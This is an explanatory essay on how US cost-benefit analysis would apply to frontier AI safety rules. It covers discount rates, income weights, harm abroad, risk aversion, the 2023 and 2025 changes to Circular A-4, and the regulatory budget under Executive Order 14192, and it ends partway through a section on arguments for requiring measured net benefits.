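# Cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI safety rules: income weights, discount rates and catastrophic risk

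## How a regulatory impact analysis works and what it would count for an AI rule

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by adding up its good and bad effects, in money as far as possible, and comparing the totals. Before a United States federal agency issues a rule with large economic effects, it normally has to prepare a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates the rule's costs and benefits and compares the rule with alternatives. Agencies have done this since the 1970s, mostly for rules about familiar things such as vehicles, air pollution and workplaces.

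A frontier AI rule would be a less familiar subject for regulatory impact analysis. Such a rule would place a legal requirement on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as testing, reporting, an outside audit or a waiting period before release. Its main benefit would be a lower chance of rare disasters, and specialists disagree about whether the usual method suits that kind of benefit.

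### Who must do the analysis, and when

The requirement comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. Under the order, agencies may adopt a rule only after "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". They should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits (benefits minus costs), unless a statute requires another.

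The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, enforces this. Its staff decide which draft rules are "significant", send those drafts to other agencies for comment, and generally have up to 90 days to finish their review. An agency cannot publish a significant rule until the review ends. OIRA's administrator can also return a draft because the analysis is poor or because the rule conflicts with the President's priorities. In February 2025 President Trump extended the system to most of the independent agencies that earlier presidents had exempted, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, either of which might one day write rules for AI. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark 2025), by OIRA's acting administrator at the time, explains the procedure to these agencies.

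A full analysis is mandatory only above a threshold, currently $100 million in annual economic effects. Clark's memorandum and OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list from July 2026, both use this figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) gives $200 million, which was correct at the time because President Biden had raised the threshold from $100 million in April 2023. According to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*, President Trump restored the lower threshold by revoking Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

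A rule can also count as economically significant without reaching $100 million, if it would materially harm a sector of the economy, competition, jobs or public safety. A frontier AI rule that cost five developers $10 million a year each could therefore still need the full analysis, depending largely on how OIRA classified it. The July 2026 list includes four Commerce Department export-control rules, one of them titled "Critical Technologies Controls", and OIRA marked none of them as economically significant. Significant rules below that tier need only a lighter assessment of costs and benefits. Agencies must add a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty once a rule's effects pass $1 billion.

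### From a small cut in risk to net benefits

Agencies take their method from Circular A-4, the budget office's instructions for regulatory impact analysis. The 2003 version is now in force. The Biden administration finalized an update in November 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. To illustrate the steps, suppose an agency wants to require heavy trucks to carry a sensor that warns the driver when a cyclist is alongside. The figures for this rule are invented, except the value the agency puts on a reduced risk of death.

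The agency starts by describing the problem and why the market has not already solved it. Truck owners would pay for the sensor, but cyclists would get most of the protection, so owners buy too few. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction.

The agency then sets a baseline, its best prediction of the world without the rule. Suppose trucks now kill 80 cyclists a year, and the agency expects that number to fall to 60 anyway as some owners fit sensors voluntarily. If the rule would cut deaths to 30, the agency counts 30 lives saved a year rather than 50, because the other 20 would have survived without it.

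The agency must then put a dollar value on those 30 lives, using willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to get something. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of death that year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay for many small reductions in risk and isn't meant to measure the worth of a particular person. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because it adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

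If there are 10 million cyclists, the sensor lowers each one's yearly risk by 3 in a million. At $14.2 million per statistical life, this is worth $42.60 to each cyclist and $426 million to all of them, the same as 30 lives times $14.2 million. The calculation assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, which is reasonable for small risks but not for large ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death usually could not pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk.

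An agency must also compare alternatives, often stricter and looser versions of the same rule. Here the alternatives might be a cheap extra mirror, the sensor, and automatic braking.

| Option | Deaths avoided per year | Benefits ($ million) | Costs ($ million) | Net benefits ($ million) | Benefits per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 12 | 170 | 80 | 90 | 2.13 |
| Sensor | 30 | 426 | 300 | 126 | 1.42 |
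| Automatic braking | 35 | 497 | 400 | 97 | 1.24 |

The mirror gives the most benefit per dollar, but agencies would favor the sensor because its benefits exceed its costs by the most. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the rescinded version, explained that the ratio of benefits to costs can mislead. Moving from the mirror to the sensor saves 18 more lives for another $220 million, or about $12 million each, which is less than people would pay. Automatic braking saves five more lives than the sensor at $20 million each, which is more than they would pay.

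Timing can change the result. If truck owners pay year by year, as in the table, costs and benefits arrive together. If they instead pay $3.2 billion at the start for equipment that lasts ten years, analysts discount the later benefits, because people value money later less than money now. They divide a sum that arrives in *t* years by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. Agencies currently report results at both 3% and 7%. At 3%, ten yearly benefits of $426 million are worth about $3.63 billion today, and the rule has a net benefit of $430 million. At 7%, they are worth about $2.99 billion, and the rule has a net cost of $210 million.

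If tests suggest that the sensor could prevent anywhere from 15 to 40 deaths a year, the agency should present that range, with probabilities where it has them. At 15 deaths, the rule's costs exceed its benefits by $87 million a year. An agency with no usable estimate might instead use a break-even analysis to calculate how many deaths the sensor would have to prevent each year to cover its cost, which here is 22.

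The analysis covers in words any effects that can't be given a monetary value, such as the irritation of false alarms. The Congressional Research Service describes the analysis as one of several inputs to the decision, along with statutory mandates and the administration's priorities. Even when a statute forbids an agency to consider costs in its decision, the agency must generally do the analysis so that the public can see the likely consequences.

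### The same steps with an AI rule

In the analysis of an AI rule, the harms that the rule prevents, such as fraud, cyberattacks and accidents, are its benefits. The rule's costs include the gains from AI, such as faster drug discovery and cheaper software, that people lose or get later because of it. Economists call these lost gains forgone benefits. The terms often confuse people because in everyday talk the gains are the benefits of AI and the harms are its costs. If a new model would bring its users $40 billion of value a year, a rule that postpones its release by three months costs them about $10 billion, which could be far more than the developer spends on compliance. In an analysis of repealing the rule, the earlier release is a benefit and the extra risk is a cost.

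If a waiting period sends customers from one developer to a rival, the first developer's lost sales are mostly a transfer, which agencies report separately from costs. The cost to society is whatever the customers lose by using a worse product, plus any waste in the switch.

Clark points out that a rule requiring firms to collect and disclose safety information makes people safer only if somebody acts on the information, for instance by adopting a better practice. The analysis should then also count the cost of that practice. If an agency required developers to report dangerous capabilities and claimed the benefit of the safeguards that followed, it would have to count the cost of those safeguards as well as the cost of the paperwork.

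The baseline is harder to set than it was for trucks. An agency would have to predict what developers would do without the rule, including tests they already run voluntarily, in an industry whose products change every few months. The more they would do anyway, the smaller the rule's benefits and costs. If Congress had ordered the rule, the agency would generally compare the first rule issued under the statute with a world without the statute, so that the analysis showed the effects of the law as well as the agency's own choices. The agency could easily list alternatives to compare, such as reporting alone, reporting with outside audits, and both with a waiting period.

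### Why developers might supply too little safety

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose writers included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that self-regulation is unlikely to protect the public well enough from the most capable models. It gives three reasons for targeted rules: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly to people who strip out the safeguards. These are reasons to think the risk is serious. An economist would still ask why developers, who know their models best, would not deal with it themselves, and there are several possible answers.

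The simplest market failure an AI rule could address is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients bear most of the harm, and they may have no dealings with the developer.

Competition can make this worse. Suppose two developers each think three months of extra testing is worth $50 million to them, and the tests cost $20 million. Both come out ahead if both wait, but a developer that waits alone loses another $200 million in sales to the other, so neither waits. Both might welcome a law that bound them equally. Racing could undermine safety in this way, but we would need evidence to know how strongly real developers feel the pressure.

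A firm also can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Imagine a developer worth $50 billion whose model could cause a $500 billion disaster. A $100 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 1 in 1,000. This would be worthwhile for society because it removes $500 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, even if a court holds it responsible for everything, so the precaution saves it only $50 million a year in expected liability. A firm that considered only its own balance sheet would decline. Ordinary product liability works tolerably well for products like faulty ladders, but it gives firms too little incentive to prevent losses larger than they can pay.

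Developers have reputations to protect and customers who want reliable products, and an analyst must account for those motives in the baseline. Clark tells agencies not to assume that a market failure exists or that a single policy would correct it. They should measure the size of the failure, and if they cannot find one, an estimate of positive net benefits may mean they have left out costs or made an implausible assumption. This standard is hard to meet for frontier AI because the most important harms have not happened, so there is little to measure.

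### Concentrated gains, thin harms and rare disasters

The common description of the AI problem, that a few companies get rich while everybody else carries the risk, combines three features that an analyst would handle differently.

A standard analysis counts a dollar of profit the same whether it goes to one shareholder or is split among a million households, so the concentration of gains doesn't by itself change the estimated net benefit. It matters only if the analyst applies distributional weights, which are multipliers that make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person.

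Harm spread thinly across many people needs no special treatment either. If 250 million people each lose $2, the total includes the full $500 million, provided somebody has estimated the loss.

Analysts count a rare disaster as its probability times the harm it would cause. If a rule cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people by 1 in 1,000, the analyst records ten expected deaths avoided, worth $142 million a year, the same as for a rule that reliably saves ten people every year. People disagree about whether the two rules are equally good and whether anyone can know the 1 in 1,000 figure.

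Harms spread thinly over many people do cause trouble in politics, and the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic explanation. Suppose the rule that prevents those $2 losses would cost five developers $50 million a year each. Its benefits are $500 million and its costs $250 million, so its net benefits are $250 million. Each developer has up to $50 million a year at stake, enough to justify hiring lobbyists even if the other four contribute nothing, and in a group of five it is easy to see who hasn't paid. A member of the public has only $2 at stake. Writing to an agency takes time worth more than that, one more letter will hardly change the outcome, and people benefit from everyone else's letters whether or not they write. So most people sensibly do nothing, and a small group with less to lose in total can beat a large group with more. Olson thought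 that large groups usually overcome this only when they can compel members to pay or offer them something extra for joining.

Olson's argument is about which rules governments adopt, and it would hold even if agencies made no errors in their calculations. Multiplying the public's $500 million by some factor to offset its weak lobbying would be a mistake, because the sum already includes all the $2 losses. If anything, a sound analysis helps the larger group by calculating a total that no individual had reason to work out. Lobbying can still affect the analysis through the numbers that go into it. Developers know their own compliance costs and can pay consultants to document them, while nobody keeps accounts for the people with $2 at stake. OIRA also hosts calls with members of the public who ask to discuss a rule under review, and by Olson's logic most of those requests would come from groups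 that are already organised. Some of these groups may support the rule. For example, a large developer may lobby for a rule that it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot.

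## What the US guidance says, and how it changed in 2023 and 2025

The figures in a regulatory impact analysis depend on who supplies the data and on OMB's instructions, Circular A-4. OMB changed the circular twice in fifteen months, and agencies are now back to using a text that is more than twenty years old. The 2023 version still matters because it shows what OMB at the time thought was wrong with the old method, and because a later administration could revive it.

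| Question | 2003 text, now in force | 2023 text, withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | Agencies report results at both 3% and 7% | Agencies use 2% |
| Effects on later generations | Agencies may add a lower positive rate as a check | The rate falls slowly, to 1.1% by the 2160s |
| Income weights | Agencies describe separately who gains and who loses | Agencies may give poorer people's dollars more weight, even in the main estimate |
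| Effects outside the US | The main estimate covers US citizens and residents, and agencies report other effects separately | The same starting point, with several reasons for putting foreign effects in the main estimate |
| Risk aversion | Agencies generally assume that people care only about the average outcome | Agencies should allow for risk aversion where it matters |
| Irreversible harm | Stresses the value of waiting for better information | Also stresses the danger of waiting |
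| Effects without a price | Agencies describe them, and may use break-even analysis | Nearly the same |

### The reasoning behind 3%, 7% and 2%

The two usual reasons to discount are that people will probably be richer in the future, so an extra dollar will mean less to them, and that most people would rather have good things sooner. OMB used government bond yields to estimate the discount rate. Someone who buys a ten-year Treasury note gives up spending now in return for more later and takes almost no risk, so the yield after inflation roughly measures how much extra people want for waiting. In 2003, that yield had averaged about 3% over the previous thirty years.

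The 7% rate is OMB's estimate of what private capital earns before tax. If a rule makes a company spend $100 million on compliance instead of on a new factory, society loses whatever the factory would have produced, and factories usually earn more than bonds. Agencies seldom know whether a rule's costs come out of consumption or investment, so they report results at both rates.

OMB got the 2% rate by repeating its 2003 bond calculation with newer data. It used the yield on ordinary Treasury notes minus consumer price inflation for 1993 to 2002, and the yield on inflation-protected Treasury securities for 2003 to 2022. The average was 1.7%, and OMB added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a price index that shows lower inflation. The result was lower than in 2003 because real interest rates had fallen.

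OMB dropped the 7% rate in 2023. It argued that private returns include payment for risk, monopoly profits and gains that firms make at other people's expense, none of which shows how society should trade the present against the future. To account for lost investment, analysts would instead multiply each dollar of displaced investment by a figure between 1.0 and 1.2, called the shadow price of capital, and then discount everything at 2%.

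In OMB's example, a rule costs $100 million in its first year and brings $50 million in benefits a year for five years. Its net benefits are $137.6 million at a 2% discount rate. They drop to $118.0 million if all the costs and none of the benefits fall on investment, and rise to $184.8 million if all the benefits and none of the costs do. This adjustment for effects on investment would matter for a frontier AI rule because AI developers invest heavily. But it raises a $100 million cost to at most $120 million, while a 7% discount rate can remove nearly all the value of a distant benefit.

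The 2023 guidance set a discount rate of 2.0% for effects up to 2079, falling gradually to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172, according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The rate declines because future interest rates are uncertain. If the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, a dollar a hundred years away is worth either 37 cents or 5 cents today, or 21 cents on average. A single rate of about 1.6% gives the same value, which is lower than the 2% average of the two rates. Over ten years the equivalent single rate is 1.95%, so the uncertainty hardly matters.

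### When the choice of rate changes the answer

A benefit of $1 ten years away is worth 82 cents today at a 2% discount rate, 74 cents at 3% and 51 cents at 7%. At the same rates, a benefit of $1 fifty years away is worth 37 cents, 23 cents and 3 cents.

A hypothetical frontier AI rule costs $300 million now and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000, for an expected benefit of $1 billion before discounting. If the disaster would strike in ten years, that benefit is worth $820 million today at a 2% discount rate, $744 million at 3% and $508 million at 7%, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test at all three rates. If the disaster would strike in fifty years, the benefit is worth $372 million, $228 million and $34 million at those rates, and the rule passes only at 2%.

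Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the present value of a benefit by less than 1.3 if it arrives in five years, by 1.6 at ten years and by 11 at fifty. Climate policy depends heavily on the rate because most of the harm lies decades ahead. People who worry about AI systems of the next few years have much less reason to care about it, and their estimates of the probability of disaster usually differ from those of sceptics by far more than a factor of 1.6.

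If a disaster causes losses that never end, however, the discount rate matters even when the disaster is close. A loss of $1 every year forever, beginning eleven years from now, is worth about $41 today at 2%, $25 at 3% and $7 at 7%. A catastrophe that killed most people or permanently shrank the economy would cause lasting losses of this kind. OMB advised in 2023 that an analysis of a rule against catastrophes might count the long-run effects on future generations as well as the harm to the immediate victims. It also told agencies not to leave out an effect merely because it was very uncertain, though it urged particular care with highly speculative ones.

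### What the peer reviewers said about the lower rate

Nine outside experts reviewed the draft, and OMB published their reviews in *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4* (Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues, 2023). The draft set a discount rate of 1.7%. OMB raised it to 2.0% in the final version, as Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so some of the reviewers' criticism no longer applies.

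They thought 1.7% was falsely precise, and almost all thought it was too low. Christina Romer, an economist at Berkeley, pointed out that loose monetary policy had held Treasury yields down for much of the previous fifteen years. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale noted that many low-income households don't own Treasury bonds, so bond yields are weak evidence of how those households weigh the present against the future. William Pizer objected that a bond pays out whatever happens, while the benefits of most government projects are less certain. He suggested adding about one percentage point for risk, which would give 3%.

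The economist Glenn Blomquist, one of the nine reviewers, later collected their main comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist 2025). He finds a near consensus that the central rate should be about 3%, but the comments he quotes look more divided. Joseph Cordes, Scott Farrow and Pizer favored 3%, and Blomquist wanted at least 3.4%. Gillingham and Kip Viscusi suggested 2%, although Viscusi would have shown 3% alongside it. Romer preferred 2% to 3%, and Joseph Aldy called the reduction reasonable. The reviewers agreed more clearly that agencies should show results at several rates, but OMB still chose a single default.

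Pizer's point about risk applies differently to safety rules. Most public investments bring the largest benefits when the economy does well, which is when people need them least. OMB allowed for this in federal spending programs by adding a premium to the 2% rate, which gave 3.1%. A rule that prevents disasters brings its benefits when things would otherwise go badly, and OMB acknowledged, using the example of pandemic preparation, that such a rule calls for a rate lower than 2%, if anything. Most frontier AI rules would presumably belong in the same group, which weakens the argument for applying 3% to them.

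### Whether harm abroad counts

Under the 2003 circular, an agency's main estimate covers US citizens and residents, and the agency reports effects on other people separately. OMB kept this as the usual starting point in 2023 but allowed agencies to include foreigners in the main estimate if foreign effects were a useful stand-in for effects on Americans or on US interests that they couldn't measure directly. Agencies could also include them if counting global effects might encourage other countries to adopt similar rules, or if the law required it. OMB had greenhouse gases in mind, because it had concluded in 2021 that nobody could practically separate the harm of emissions to Americans from the harm to everyone else.

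For AI, the choice of scope could matter more than the discount rate. Suppose criminals might use a model to start a pandemic that kills 24 million people, one million of them in the United States, and a rule would cut the annual chance of this by 1 in 100,000. On average, the rule would save 10 American lives a year, worth $142 million at the Department of Transportation's figure, and 240 lives worldwide, worth $3.4 billion. If the rule cost $500 million a year, it would fail a test that counted only American lives but easily pass one that counted lives worldwide.

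But agencies wouldn't necessarily use the American figure for everyone. Pizer argued that they should value effects abroad by what the people affected would pay, and people in poorer countries can pay less. If the average for the other 230 lives were $2 million each, the worldwide benefit would be $602 million and the rule would pass only narrowly. Because OMB asked for consistency, a global analysis must also include costs abroad, such as the losses of foreign users if a waiting period delayed a model's release everywhere.

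Viscusi disagreed with the wider scope on principle, saying that the purpose of US policy is to reflect what its citizens want, not to promote welfare worldwide. Blomquist worried that an agency could decide that domestic and global effects were inseparable and then count everything. Cordes suggested a compromise in which agencies treat the full global benefit as an upper bound and reduce it to what Americans would pay to help people elsewhere. Gillingham supported the change most strongly. He thought a purely domestic figure could mislead even about effects on Americans, because it ignores Americans living abroad and how other governments respond.

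Aldy asked agencies that count foreign effects to explain how they would tell other governments they had done so. This seems a reasonable test of the cooperation argument, since an analysis can hardly influence a country that never hears of it. Under the 2003 method, if a disaster begins abroad and spreads to the United States, the main estimate already includes the American victims. An agency that counts only domestic effects can therefore still use this harm to justify a rule, provided it can estimate how much would reach the United States.

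### Risk aversion and irreversible harm

A risk-neutral person sees no difference between losing $100 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Most people are averse to risking large losses, which is why they buy insurance that costs more on average than it pays out. Under the 2003 circular, agencies generally assume risk neutrality and must explain any other assumption. OMB reversed the emphasis in 2023, preferring certainty equivalents, meaning the sure amount a person would accept in place of an uncertain one.

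The 2023 guidance offered a simple model in which the value a person gets from income *c* is *c*<sup>1−ε</sup>/(1−ε), with ε set at 1.4. Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. We can use the model to estimate how much someone who earns $80,000 would pay to remove a 1% chance of a large loss.

| Loss if it happens | Expected loss | What the person would pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
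| 10% of income | $80 | $86 | 1.1 |
| 50% of income | $400 | $635 | 1.6 |
| 90% of income | $720 | $2,950 | 4.1 |

Risk aversion makes almost no difference to how small losses are valued, but a great deal of difference for ruinous ones. An agency that assumed risk neutrality would make little error in valuing a rule against AI-assisted fraud that costs each household a few hundred dollars, but it could badly undervalue a rule meant to prevent the collapse of the power grid and, with it, the economy.

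Several reviewers doubted that agencies should routinely calculate certainty equivalents. Pizer thought risk neutrality was still reasonable for most analyses, and Gillingham wanted certainty equivalents to be a second calculation in most cases. Romer worried that the method would be too hard for agencies and might still understate the importance of risk. Their caution makes sense for ordinary rules, which change most people's incomes very little, but it is less persuasive for rules about disasters, where the adjustment can be larger than the original estimate.

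The 2003 text's discussion of irreversible harm mainly concerns the value of waiting. If a rule would force firms to make investments they can't recover, and the agency expects to learn more soon, then acting now has the extra cost of losing the chance to decide later with better information. Agencies must weigh this cost against any harm during the delay. In 2023 OMB added that delay can be especially harmful when the damage is irreversible, such as the loss of a species.

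Both kinds of irreversibility apply to AI. Knowledge about AI is growing quickly, so a rule written this year may look wrong next year, and developers can't recover what they spent complying with it. Developers also can't recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone may have a copy. A reporting rule that costs little and is easy to repeal does well on both counts, and it produces the information the agency is waiting for.

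### The reversal in 2025

Agencies began to apply the 2023 circular on March 1, 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). In the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), a deregulation order signed on January 31, 2025, President Trump directed OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one. OMB did so on February 12 in memorandum M-25-15.

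OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) completed the change on April 8 by restoring the October 1992 version of that circular, which uses 7% as its main discount rate for public investments. Circular A-94 is the parallel guidance for federal spending programs, so it would cover a government-funded AI testing center but not a rule for developers. As of July 2026, OMB had issued no further memorandum on Circular A-4.

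Critics could fairly ask whether OMB was allowed to reverse the 2023 circular in twelve days. The Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 2000, tells OMB to issue guidelines that standardize how agencies measure costs and benefits, and to arrange independent outside peer review of those guidelines. OMB cited the act as one of its authorities for the 2023 circular, and took seven months to get from a published draft to a final text, with public comments and the nine reviews in between. Critics could argue that replacing one set of guidelines with another uses the same power, which Congress made subject to review.

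Defenders of the reinstatement could reply that the 2003 text went through public comment and peer review when it was new, and that the act doesn't specify whether an old text needs a second review before OMB reinstates it. This reply seems fairly strong, but it assumes the act requires review of documents rather than decisions. Even a successful challenge might not achieve much, since OMB could hold the review and then reinstate the same text.

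The reviewers criticized the 2023 circular without endorsing the old one. Gillingham advised OMB not to go back to 3% and 7%. Cordes had wanted a 3% default and opposed income weights in the main estimate, but after the reversal he republished his comments, with some caveats, as *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). If OMB had wanted guidance with wide support among economists, it could probably have kept much of the 2023 text, raised the central rate a little and moved the weights to an appendix.

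### The ten-for-one rule and the regulatory budget

Executive Order 14192 also created a test for new rules that is separate from cost-benefit analysis. When an agency proposes or issues a new regulation, it must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal and must offset the new rule's costs with savings from the repeals. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of each agency's new and repealed rules had to be "significantly less than zero". From 2026, the OMB director sets each agency an annual allowance, which may be positive or negative. An agency can't exceed it unless the law requires the rule or the director approves in writing.

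OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) explains how agencies should offset new rules with repeals. The requirement applies to new rules that OIRA considers significant and that have any net cost, and to significant guidance documents. Repeals of any size count, and an agency can also get credit for simplifying a form or withdrawing guidance. Agencies can save unused repeals for later years. A whole cabinet department counts as one agency, so if the Commerce Department wrote an AI rule, it could offset it by loosening fishing regulations, though not by adjusting routine yearly catch limits.

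OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* describes how agencies should compare one-time and recurring costs and savings. Agencies normally assume that a rule lasts forever and convert its costs and savings to a constant annual amount using a 7% discount rate. A one-time cost or saving of $200 million becomes $14 million a year, the interest that $200 million would earn annually at 7%. A cost of $200 million a year forever has a present value of about $2.9 billion, so an agency can't offset it with a one-time saving of $200 million.

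The 7% rate makes it easier for an agency to offset permanent costs with one-time savings. A one-time saving of $200 million counts as $14 million a year at 7% but only $6 million at 3%, so at 3% the agency would need more than twice as many such savings. OIRA says the choice of 7% doesn't favor either side, because a cost may come before or after the saving that offsets it. That is true of timing in general, but not quite true when one-time savings offset permanent costs.

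The last section's rule for five AI developers, which costs $250 million a year and prevents $500 million of harm, passes the cost-benefit test. The regulatory budget counts only its cost, which has a present value of about $3.6 billion. If the agency's allowance is zero, it must find savings of the same value, which would take about eighteen separate one-time savings of $200 million. If it can't find them, the rule fails unless the director allows it or an exemption applies.

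The budget doesn't count a rule's benefits, so two rules with the same cost need the same offset even if one has no benefits. Agencies also can't reclassify benefits as savings. OMB gives the example of medical costs that a safety rule prevents, which agencies have traditionally recorded as benefits and must keep recording that way. If an AI rule prevented $500 million of cyberattack damage, none of that would reduce its cost in the budget.

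Agencies have little reason to revisit old rules, and a budget cap gives them one. But the cap is a poor way to choose among new rules, and it is especially awkward for a field like AI, which has few old federal rules to repeal. OMB insists that the budget doesn't replace cost-benefit analysis, and in practice a new rule has to satisfy both. Agencies must still weigh benefits under Executive Order 12866 for repeals as well as new rules, so an agency couldn't properly repeal a valuable rule just to make room for another.

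Under the order, from fiscal year 2026, an agency also can't issue a rule unless it appears in the latest Unified Regulatory Agenda (the government's published list of planned rules), the law requires it, or the OMB director approves it in advance. If a new model had an unexpected and dangerous capability, the responsible agency would need that approval before it could issue an unlisted rule in response.

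### Independent agencies and exemptions

OMB also applies the regulatory budget to the independent agencies that President Trump placed under OIRA review with Executive Order 14215 on February 18, 2025. For the Federal Reserve, the budget covers supervision of banks and other financial institutions but not monetary policy. In AI regulation, the budget could most constrain agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which has fewer rules to repeal than a cabinet department. An agency without enough repeals of its own can ask the OMB director to let it use another agency's surplus.

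The exemptions are narrower than they first appear. Executive Order 14192 exempts regulations that concern military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions, and those about an agency's own organization or staff. The director can exempt other categories. Many people consider advanced AI a national security matter, so an agency might expect a frontier AI rule to qualify.

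OMB's guidance makes that difficult. To count as a national security rule, a regulation must have improved national or homeland security as its main direct benefit, and the agency's cost-benefit analysis must show this. For an ordinary binding rule, the agency and OIRA must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip public notice and comment, which the law allows when that procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The exemption therefore suits urgent rules better, since an agency that spent a year consulting developers and the public about an audit rule would have trouble arguing that it had no time for notice and comment.

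Other exemptions mostly delay the offsets. An agency that faces an emergency in health, safety or finance may issue its rule first and find the offsets afterwards. It can usually do the same when a deadline set by a court or Congress is about to expire. Rules with trivial costs may be fully exempt, and OMB's example is a rule that costs $50,000 in total. If Congress ordered an agency to write a frontier AI rule by a fixed date, the agency could meet the date, but it would generally have to offset the cost as soon as practicable. Any provisions it added beyond what Congress required might not qualify for the delay.

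## The case for requiring measured net benefits before any AI rule

Some defenders of the 2003 circular would want agencies to follow it whichever party held the White House. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, argues in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) that it lasted twenty years under very different presidents because it gave each of them neutral information about what a rule would achieve and cost. The Cornell economist Donald Kenkel makes a similar case in *Economic Efficiency-based Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Their comments don't deal with AI, but others, mostly writers at free-market think tanks, have applied the same principles to it.

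Supporters of this requirement say an agency that wants to regulate AI should show that a problem exists, estimate how much the rule would reduce it, and check that the gains are worth the costs. They differ over how strict to be. Dudley says the analysis informs a decision without settling it. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Policies* (2025), treats positive net benefits as a necessary condition for an economically viable rule.

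### A benefit nobody has measured can justify any cost

Supporters of this requirement worry about the kind of reasoning found in *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, two legal scholars who want governments to build up their capacity to regulate AI. The paper starts from the premise that AI may soon transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It concludes that, for governments, "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" will be worth the cost.

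If an analyst values a global catastrophe at $100 trillion, a rule that cuts its probability by 1 in a million is worth $100 million, and one that cuts it by 1 in 100,000 is worth $1 billion. Nobody could observe which of these effects a rule had, or whether it slightly raised the risk instead. An official who is free to choose the assumed risk reduction can justify a reporting rule, a licence or a total ban equally well.

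James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), compares this to "Pascal's mugging". In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of that name, an unarmed mugger promises the victim a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for the wallet today. A victim who decided only by multiplying the reward by its probability would hand over the wallet, however implausible the promise, if the reward was large enough.

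Broughel thinks cost-benefit arithmetic can mislead here, so he asks for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He expects most such claims to fail this test, but accepts that any that pass may deserve heavy spending. The rest of his procedure follows the 2003 circular, except that he stresses choosing in advance the data that will be used to track a rule's success. He argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development fails to show that a problem exists, because its signatories assumed, with little evidence, that more computing power meant more danger. He made this argument three years ago, about much weaker models than today's, but an agency could apply the same test now.

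Kenkel adds that an agency that lets an unmeasured effect decide the matter has still assigned that effect a dollar value without saying so. His example is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) proposed ban on menthol cigarettes, which the agency expected to bring $18.9 billion a year in benefits from reduced secondhand smoke. Suppose the ban also led to 5,000 new civil liberties violations a year as police pursued illegal sellers. By going ahead, the FDA would value each violation at less than $3.78 million, a figure it lacks the expertise to support. Similarly, an agency that imposed a $500 million AI rule for unmeasured safety gains would be judging those gains worth at least as much as preventing about 35 deaths a year.

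### Fear as a guide to risk

Several of these writers also think officials and voters overreact to frightening possibilities. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) is suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes passionate about an issue. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Pethokoukis (2026) traces calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism.

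These claims about motives don't show that the fears are wrong. Dudley makes a stronger argument, based on how agencies assess chemicals. Assessors who are unsure often lean toward overstating the danger, and the margins they add can compound. If an AI agency doubled each of its estimates of the chance of an attack, the model's contribution to it and the resulting damage, it would overstate the benefit of preventing the attack by a factor of eight.

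People also underrate dangers they haven't seen. Winter and Bullock recall that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed Covid-19 as less prevalent than the flu. Fear is therefore a weak reason to expect AI in particular to be overregulated, but a better reason to make agencies publish their estimates, so that critics can correct errors in either direction.

Dudley also argues that agencies should use average outcomes and make no allowance for risk aversion, because regulation covers large populations in which gains and losses even out. That reasoning fits car safety much better than a catastrophe that would strike everyone at once.

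### The costs of products that never appear

Compliance costs show up in company accounts, but the larger loss may be products that are never built. In a June 2025 analysis of state and local AI rules, the Cato Institute describes the long-run cost of regulation as the projects and innovations it prevents.

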